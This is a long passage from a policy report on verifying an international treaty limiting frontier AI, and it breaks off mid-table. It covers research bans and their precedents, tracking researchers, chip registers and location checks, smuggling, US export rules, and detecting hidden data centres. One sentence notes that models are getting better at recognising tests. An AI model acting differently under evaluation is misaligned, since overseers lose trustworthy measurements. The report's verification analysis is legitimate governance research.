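However, ESM3 also shows that leaving data out doesn't fully remove an ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers got the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would need to revise their levels if models can learn dangerous traits from ordinary sequence data, and some models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. A stricter rule would make it harder to build competitive models. The National Academies' *The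 Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the main option is to exclude large swaths of data, while the most competitive models train on enormous volumes.

Access controls could also slow the response to an epidemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions during an outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that an expert panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

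The scheme has a larger gap as a limit between rival governments. It sets out how the holder of data would check a user and how a national board would classify data, but not how one country could check another. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the scheme can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A government that wanted the data could produce it in its own laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a right to inspect them. The controls are therefore better suited to keeping data from individuals and small groups than from governments.

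### Why nobody can recall a published method

Algorithms are even easier to copy than data, because a useful method may take only a few pages to describe. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, in an openly available paper in 2017. To withdraw it now, a government would have to delete every copy of the paper and of the programs that use it, and many thousands of engineers would still remember how it works.

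Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that governments never had a monopoly on this knowledge. They count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Companies keep some of their newest methods secret, but Scher thinks such secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. He estimates that openly available methods are perhaps several months behind.

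The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore accepts existing methods and restricts the search for new ones. It covers research that would:

- make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- allow training outside monitored sites, for example across many small clusters;
- improve the manufacture of AI chips;
- produce faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that without a ban, better algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous.

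The treaty's main precedents are American. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out on their own. This doctrine is known as "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. Two later disputes tested how well the United States could restrict knowledge that was already spreading.

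### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government argued that the information was still "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it existed, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the article.

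Keeping the secret then became harder. On the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a researcher found a revealing government report that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

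The court order held for about six months and made the article famous. Because the government withdrew, the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but secrecy contributed little to that outcome. A builder would first have needed a working fission bomb, which requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and controls on those materials still worked after the attempt to keep the knowledge secret had failed.

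### Encryption

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The rule did little to stop determined people. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1994 the State Department decided that exporting encryption code on a disk required a licence, even though exporting the same code in a printed book did not. PGP's developers later published its code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

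Companies had more to lose. Netscape wanted to sell its web browser abroad, so it offered foreigners a version with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. The government moved commercial encryption to civilian export controls at the end of 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

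For several years, the controls weakened the encryption that most people outside the United States used, but anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it. A ban on AI research would probably have a similarly uneven effect. It would bind companies with investors, customers and a payroll, which do most frontier research. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But a government running its own secret project would have no reason to fear prosecution.

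The United States acted largely alone in both attempts, so foreigners were free to publish what Americans could not. If all the leading countries enforced the same ban under a treaty, there would be fewer places to publish, but each government would need to know whether the others were enforcing it.

### Looking for forbidden research

Research leaves a physical trace when it needs many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. About half needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. The draft treaty would allow such work on unmonitored clusters, which it limits to 16 H100s.

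The transformer shows how small these experiments can be. Barnett puts all the training runs in the 2017 paper at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need:

(4 × 10^19) ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

Another nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation to develop, because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many chips, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

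Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, work inside closed companies and later tests at larger scale. Leaving out the larger tests matters most for detection. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to find out which are worth using. The compute used to develop new methods has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If hardware needs keep growing as they have, the median method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. But a ban could reverse that trend, since researchers with few chips would look for methods that need few.

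Inspectors therefore have their best chance of catching a new method when someone tries to use it at scale. Scher proposes that they review the code of every training run on monitored clusters, perhaps with software, and look for techniques unknown before the ban. A cheat who discovered a method on a small hidden cluster would expose it by using it to train a large model at a declared site. The check fails if the cheat also has a large hidden site. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the review covered all the code and that nobody had fooled any reviewing software.

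As a further check, known AI companies could register research plans in advance, submit results before publication and accept resident auditors, much as US nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Outsiders could also test a company's new models for improvements that its declared compute and methods don't explain. Scher thinks the results would justify further investigation at most, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from its inputs and models are getting better at recognising tests.

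### How many people could advance the frontier

A ban on research is easier to verify if few people could break it. Scher and colleagues give a range of estimates for the sizes of the groups that inspectors might watch.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
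| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is based on a total of 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models, with an allowance for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish enough detail. The figure for critical people rests on weaker evidence, including an interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Neither figure measures how many others could learn the work if a government paid them to.

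Still, a small population of skilled people would make secret recruitment harder. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government might struggle to hire top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Researchers in the field know one another, and people who stop publishing, quit well-paid jobs or move abroad leave traces.

The chance of detection also grows with the size of the team. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has only a 2% chance of noticing any one recruit's disappearance, and that each recruit is an independent risk. For a team of n people, the chance of noticing at least one is:

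1 − 0.98^n

This comes to about 95% for a team of 150 and 18% for a team of ten. The risks wouldn't be independent, because one good cover story could hide a whole team. Investigators would also face false alarms. If one in ten of the 5,000 company researchers changed jobs or fell silent each year for ordinary reasons, there would be 500 cases to examine.

### Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers

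Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. They would also track where these people work and place auditors in organisations whose legal work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but a government with something to hide could use this right to intimidate the researcher. Better lie detection would help, but Scher notes that research has not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

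Finding other work for AI researchers may matter as much as interviewing them. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. A ban on frontier AI research would put many well-paid people out of work, and they might need similar help.

Scher and Thiergart judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. The draft treaty would allow anonymous reports, cancel any contract that forbids whistleblowers to speak, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying them. A US programme for reporting breaches of securities law pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues made payment optional in the treaty, however, because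 governments may see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful test of how much to expect from whistleblowers, since it had far more staff than a secret AI project would need. Vladimir Pasechnik's account of it was the kind of evidence that a whistleblower programme is meant to produce, but he defected fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Better protection might have brought someone forward sooner. Even a delay of a few years, though, would give a secret AI project enough time to succeed.

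### Objections to controlling research and people

The most obvious harm is to scientific freedom. Scher warns that governments could use these checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft treaty increases this danger by restricting any research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence and letting an international body change the definition later. Researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US rules on dangerous biological research for a similar problem: the rules require scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious.

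Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. However, they restricted only a short list of experiments and did not have to answer foreign officials' questions about their jobs.

Barnett acknowledges in *The Closing Window* that tracking researchers would fail if they moved to countries that refuse to cooperate or are hard to monitor. Klyman and Piliero note that large transfers of nuclear equipment and scientists across borders are relatively easy to notice. An AI researcher, by contrast, can emigrate with a laptop, or stay at home and use chips in another country remotely. The draft treaty tries to cover remote work by making each government responsible for its part, whether it hosts the company, the employee or the chips, but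 this provision doesn't cover countries that haven't signed.

A government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres probably won't let them into secret research programmes either. Barnett points out that this is a problem even if no forbidden programme exists, because rivals need evidence that there isn't one. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories also employ people who already can't discuss their work, so if an AI researcher takes a job at one, outsiders may notice the move but not learn whether the work breaks the treaty.

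Small projects would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips, but concede that a few people could pursue an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

### When AI systems do the research

Controls on skilled people can limit AI development only while the research depends on them. AI companies are trying to automate this research, and their own figures suggest rapid progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*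 (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code that a model writes is also weak evidence of who had the ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

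There is less independent evidence, and it is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle whether agents can do open-ended research, and newer models may do better.

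Automation also hasn't yet produced an obvious acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it found that the best score had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI systems were already making research much faster, the score should have begun to rise more quickly. It may be too early to tell, since most of the increase that Anthropic reports came in the six months before that measurement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, conclude that there is good evidence of progress towards automated research, but that it is much less clear how far it will speed up AI development.

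They also point out that the companies have the best information but disclose little of it. Two bills introduced in Congress in summer 2026 would require them to disclose more. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research.

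Verification would become harder well before AI research was fully automated. If AI systems allowed a government to cut its secret team from 150 people to ten, the chance of detection in the earlier example would fall from 95% to 18%. The remaining staff could be loyal officials instead of well-known researchers, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher concludes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only compute.

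It is uncertain how much compute automated AI research would need. If progress depends on large experiments, even a fully automated project will need a site big enough for inspectors to find. If it depends more on ideas and programming, a capable model on a small hidden cluster could get much further. Scher suggests preventing the training of such models or monitoring what AI systems are asked to do. Monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists, but inspectors can monitor only the systems running on chips they have already found.

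## Counting and tracking AI chips

An AI researcher can work from a laptop in any country, but a large training run still needs thousands of chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre where it runs. No governments have agreed to such a system, but the United States controls exports of AI chips and, since November 2026, has restricted who may rent them abroad. These controls provide some experience of what tracking can achieve and how it fails.

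### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, and quantifiable because the number of chips and their speed limit how many calculations they can do in a month.

Excludability has a limit, however. Even if a government stops a company from owning chips, the company may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country.

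Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways to use these properties, including an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs. They warn that controls could expose commercial secrets, threaten privacy, concentrate power, and encourage buyers to evade the controls or turn to suppliers outside the system. They recommend exempting small-scale computing.

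### Who makes AI chips

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. TSMC dominates both fabrication and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other company can match TSMC's scale or low defect rate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, controls civilian goods that could help make a bomb. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

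Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips is technically feasible today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing a few plants, and nobody can yet secretly build a factory for leading AI chips. But a halt would also cut off chips for every permitted use, so governments would be slow to order one.

AI chip production may not stay concentrated in a few leading firms. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that Chinese companies could eventually copy the leading firms, and that export controls give them a reason to try. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in September 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026. In the same article, the historian Chris Miller judged that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than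 anything China could make.

Chinese factories also still depend on foreign equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the lithography company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue. But the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines there.

Both the number and the quality of the chips China makes matter for an agreement, because a large cluster of slower chips can do the same work as a small cluster of fast ones. If China signed, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. If it didn't, other governments could slow its production only by withholding machines, parts and servicing.

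### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of chip controls often compare compute with uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy. Belfield uses it to propose a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

AI Frontiers objects that nuclear controls work because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to obtain, and that AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively. Chips come closest, but people have smuggled large numbers of them despite US export controls. Better algorithms can partly replace chips, and anyone can copy a finished model.

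Uranium ore is fairly common, so the objection overstates its scarcity. The hard part is enriching it. Chip fabrication is the equivalent step, and fewer companies can do it well. The comparison fails mainly after production, because enriched uranium stays in guarded stores while chips go on sale.

One way to test the comparison is to work out a significant quantity for chips. No government has set one, but any limit on training compute implies one. Take a limit of 10^25 FLOP and H100s that run at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s:

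10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years

One H100 would need 800 years to break the limit, so a violator would need 800 H100s for a year or 3,200 for three months. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, so 800 is about one in 25,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but the figure is probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI normally gives its totals in that unit, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million in January. The choice of unit affects how many chips inspectors would have to count. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, so fewer than 1,400 could replace 3,200 H100s.

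The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg is 0.002% of that.

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb | 800 H100s for a year for one run of 10^25 FLOP |
| World stock | About 1,250 tonnes | 20.2 million H100-equivalents |
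| Amount needed as a share of the stock | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| Main holders | Governments with nuclear weapons | Large technology companies |
| How inspectors count it | By weight and chemical analysis, with measurement error | One by one |
| Can someone in another country use it? | No | Yes, over a network |
| After use | A bomb consumes it | The chips can start another run |

By this measure, highly enriched uranium is no scarcer than AI chips. But governments with nuclear weapons hold nearly all of it and don't sell it to countries that want a bomb, so those countries can find little to buy. Chips are on open sale in most of the world, and a buyer who wants 800 can order them as any other business would.

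Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant can't tell whether 8 kg is missing, because their measurements can be off by ten times that amount. With chips, they can check whether each one is at its registered address. Hidden chips also break down over the years, while uranium-235 stays usable for longer than any treaty will last.

How much compute counts as a significant quantity is a political choice, because the technology itself doesn't set a threshold. AI Frontiers points out that a first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. If the limit is higher, tracking can miss many more chips without letting a violator quickly exceed it. Suppose 1% of the world's chips, or 202,000, went missing and one violator collected them all. Those chips would be enough for 63 simultaneous three-month runs of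 10^25 FLOP, but a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take all of them nearly five months.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, the register would depend on the manufacturers' own figures and would miss any chips that left a factory unrecorded.

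Working chips are hard to count at the factory. A factory prints dozens of chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer and discards those that don't work. Inspectors can count the wafers, but they need test results to know how many chips are good. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each. If the operator overstates the share of defective chips by one percentage point, the records will omit 6,000 working chips, almost twice as many as a three-month training run of 10^25 FLOP needs. Inspectors would therefore have to observe the tests and watch the factory destroy its rejects.

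Memory deliveries provide an independent check on the number of chips packaged, because each type of chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks. If a chip takes six stacks and the memory makers delivered 600,000, the packaging plants should have finished about 100,000 chips, minus any they spoiled. Hiding chips at this stage would require false records at both the memory maker and the packaging plant, which are often in different countries.

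US export rules already apply at this point. They presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres and therefore need a licence. The factory or packaging company can overcome this presumption, for example if the government has approved the chip's designer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a rule issued in November removed two ways of overcoming it when the designer or its parent company is in China or certain other countries.

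When a manufacturer sells a finished chip, the register would record its identity, owner and destination. Belfield would begin by giving the most advanced chips unique identities and listing them in a register, then add a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has held each chip) and random audits, and later add functions on the chips themselves. Modern AI chips can already prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key inside the processor, which is much harder to forge than a printed serial number.

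After installation, inspectors can test the register by sampling. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at a site and 100 of them are gone. The chance that a random sample of n entries includes at least one missing chip is about:

1 − 0.99^n

A sample of 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of detection. The operator could replace missing chips with ones borrowed from another site, as a nuclear operator might borrow material, but the borrowed chips' keys wouldn't match the register.

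Every resale or move would need a new entry, ideally with reports from both seller and buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten would prohibit transfers outside the regime by default. US export controls are weak for resales because the original manufacturer may never have dealt with the final owner.

The last entry would record the chip's destruction. If owners retire 5% of the world's chips each year, that is about a million chips. Falsely reporting one in 300 of them as destroyed would leave enough for a three-month training run, so inspectors would need to see the destroyed chips, not just a certificate.

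Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking does not stop working at any particular threshold, because it follows each chip separately. They concede that a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily steal enough, for example during transport. If factories made ten million H100-equivalents in a year and tracking lost one in a thousand, the missing 10,000 would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP.

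### Who owns the chips already sold

A register started today would have to include millions of chips already running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the best public guide to who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

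The traced share is high because a few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government could bring most of the world's AI compute into a register by regulating only these companies.

The remaining 3.36 million H100-equivalents are far more than a violator needs. They would fill about 1,000 clusters of 3,200, so one illegal cluster of that size would hold about 0.1% of them. Most of these chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses, universities and small cloud companies.

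Epoch's tracing is also much less exact than a register would be. Epoch infers owners from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. For example, Epoch AI's methodology uses Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch usually counts a chip when the manufacturer books the sale, which may be when the chip reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The count excludes unsold stock, and the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips.

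Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show who uses it or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the compute they use. Epoch's separate catalogue of data centres, which includes only large facilities, covers sites that hold about 15% of the world's AI chips.

Governments could do better than Epoch, because they could demand sales records from manufacturers and declarations from owners. Comparing the two would let inspectors estimate how many chips were missing, but they would still have to find those chips.

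### Checking location by signal delay

A register says where a chip should be, and a timed signal can test whether it is there. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a proof of identity that only its secret key could have produced, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

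distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of one millisecond:

300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

A chip is usually closer than the maximum distance implied by its response time, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. A slow network can make a nearby chip look far away, but a distant chip cannot respond sooner than the speed of light allows.

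Suppose a company has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but inspectors suspect it is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. If the chip's reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of the server and can't be in China. Near a border, the time limit needs to be much shorter. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server there wouldn't show which country the chip was in.

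The costs look small. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year. The update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s has worked.

In July 2025 industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called proposed tracking requirements burdensome and asked Congress for a review of their technical feasibility first. Eastland reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. That undercuts the claim that tracking isn't feasible, although monitoring cooperative customers is easier than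 catching a government that wants to cheat.

Signal delay works only on chips that respond, which is its main weakness. A chip that is switched off or disconnected may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse or on a ship. If 2% of the world's chips were offline at any time for ordinary reasons, inspectors would have about 400,000 to account for. They could require owners to connect every chip at set intervals or show it to an inspector. A chip in a hidden cluster would then count as missing, but inspectors still wouldn't know where it was.

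The test also depends on the key staying secret, because if someone extracted it, another computer could answer in the chip's place. Chips without a suitable key would need some other check. Even a reply from the right building does not show who is using the chip or for what. Determining that requires separate checks on the chip's workload.

### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China, but the known cases are large. Transformer reports that the Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly entered the country in three months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough for ten simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP. It would also be less than 0.2% of the world's stock of AI chips, so smuggling even a small share could defeat a strict limit.

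Other reports describe smuggling on a similar scale. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. These are allegations, and the totals may include whole servers as well as chips. In an interview with Transformer, the researcher Erich Grunewald said that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

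A treaty register might not fail as badly as US export controls have, because those controls have had no register of individual chips, few enforcement staff and little cooperation from some of the countries through which the chips passed. But most known smugglers were companies looking for profit, and a government that wanted a secret cluster could also use its intelligence services and shield its suppliers from prosecution.

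### US export rules and chip bills

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in those countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

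The government has varied how strictly it applies the rule. In January, BIS replaced its presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than 25 times the 33,000 in the smuggling estimate above. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

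| Measure | Main effect | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule | Licence for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese and certain other companies | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Approved for inclusion in the annual defence bill; not yet law |
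| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | As above |
| Match Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment | As above |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards for people who report smuggling | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 and sent to the House |

The remote access rule deals with the gap that location checks leave open, in which a Chinese company uses chips that never enter China. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

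989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s, which is close to the significant quantity worked out above. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that pool their computing. It also covers chips already in place. A data centre abroad that starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence, and centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the government will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

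The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion, and to the United Arab Emirates. Companies based in the United States don't need a licence for the first five countries if the parties file monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, the quantity and the processing performance. A register would need much of this information, but the reports cover shipments and don't track each chip afterwards.

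The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 did not force companies to use location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The later version approved for the defence bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion, Eastland reports. Inventory monitoring could leave the owner to report on its own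 chips. The last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure is likely to become law.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people whose information led to a successful case 10–30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not punish staff for making one. Rewards could help most in detecting diversion through resale, because staff at a trading company may know of a diversion that is not recorded in any register.

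All these measures help the United States keep chips from other countries, but none would let China check whether American companies were observing a limit. A shared register would have to include the chips in American data centres, and China would need to trust the location checks. China lacks that trust. Its authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after Congress began to consider tracking them. Landmark servers run by both governments could reduce the problem, because each side could time the signals itself. China would still need assurance that the chip update enabling these checks did nothing else.

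## Finding undeclared computing sites

A register can show that chips are missing but not where they went, and it omits any that a government hid before signing. To find missing or hidden chips, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. Running thousands of chips takes a lot of electricity, equipment and people, which may be detectable even though the chips aren't radioactive.

### What gives a data centre away

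Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the operator has to bring in power and remove heat around the clock. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts, enough to supply roughly 8,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group catalogues data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

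Data centres are also visible to satellites while they are being built. Most take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In that time, satellites can photograph the cleared land, foundations, steel frame and arrival of cooling equipment. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how the operator will arrange the racks of chips.

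*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers' records could also reveal an undeclared site, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Builders, technicians and neighbours may know about the site too.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need the suspected government's consent from those that don't. Arms control specialists call the second group national technical means, though even these usually need somebody's help.

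| Method | Who must cooperate | What it can show | What could be mistaken for an AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
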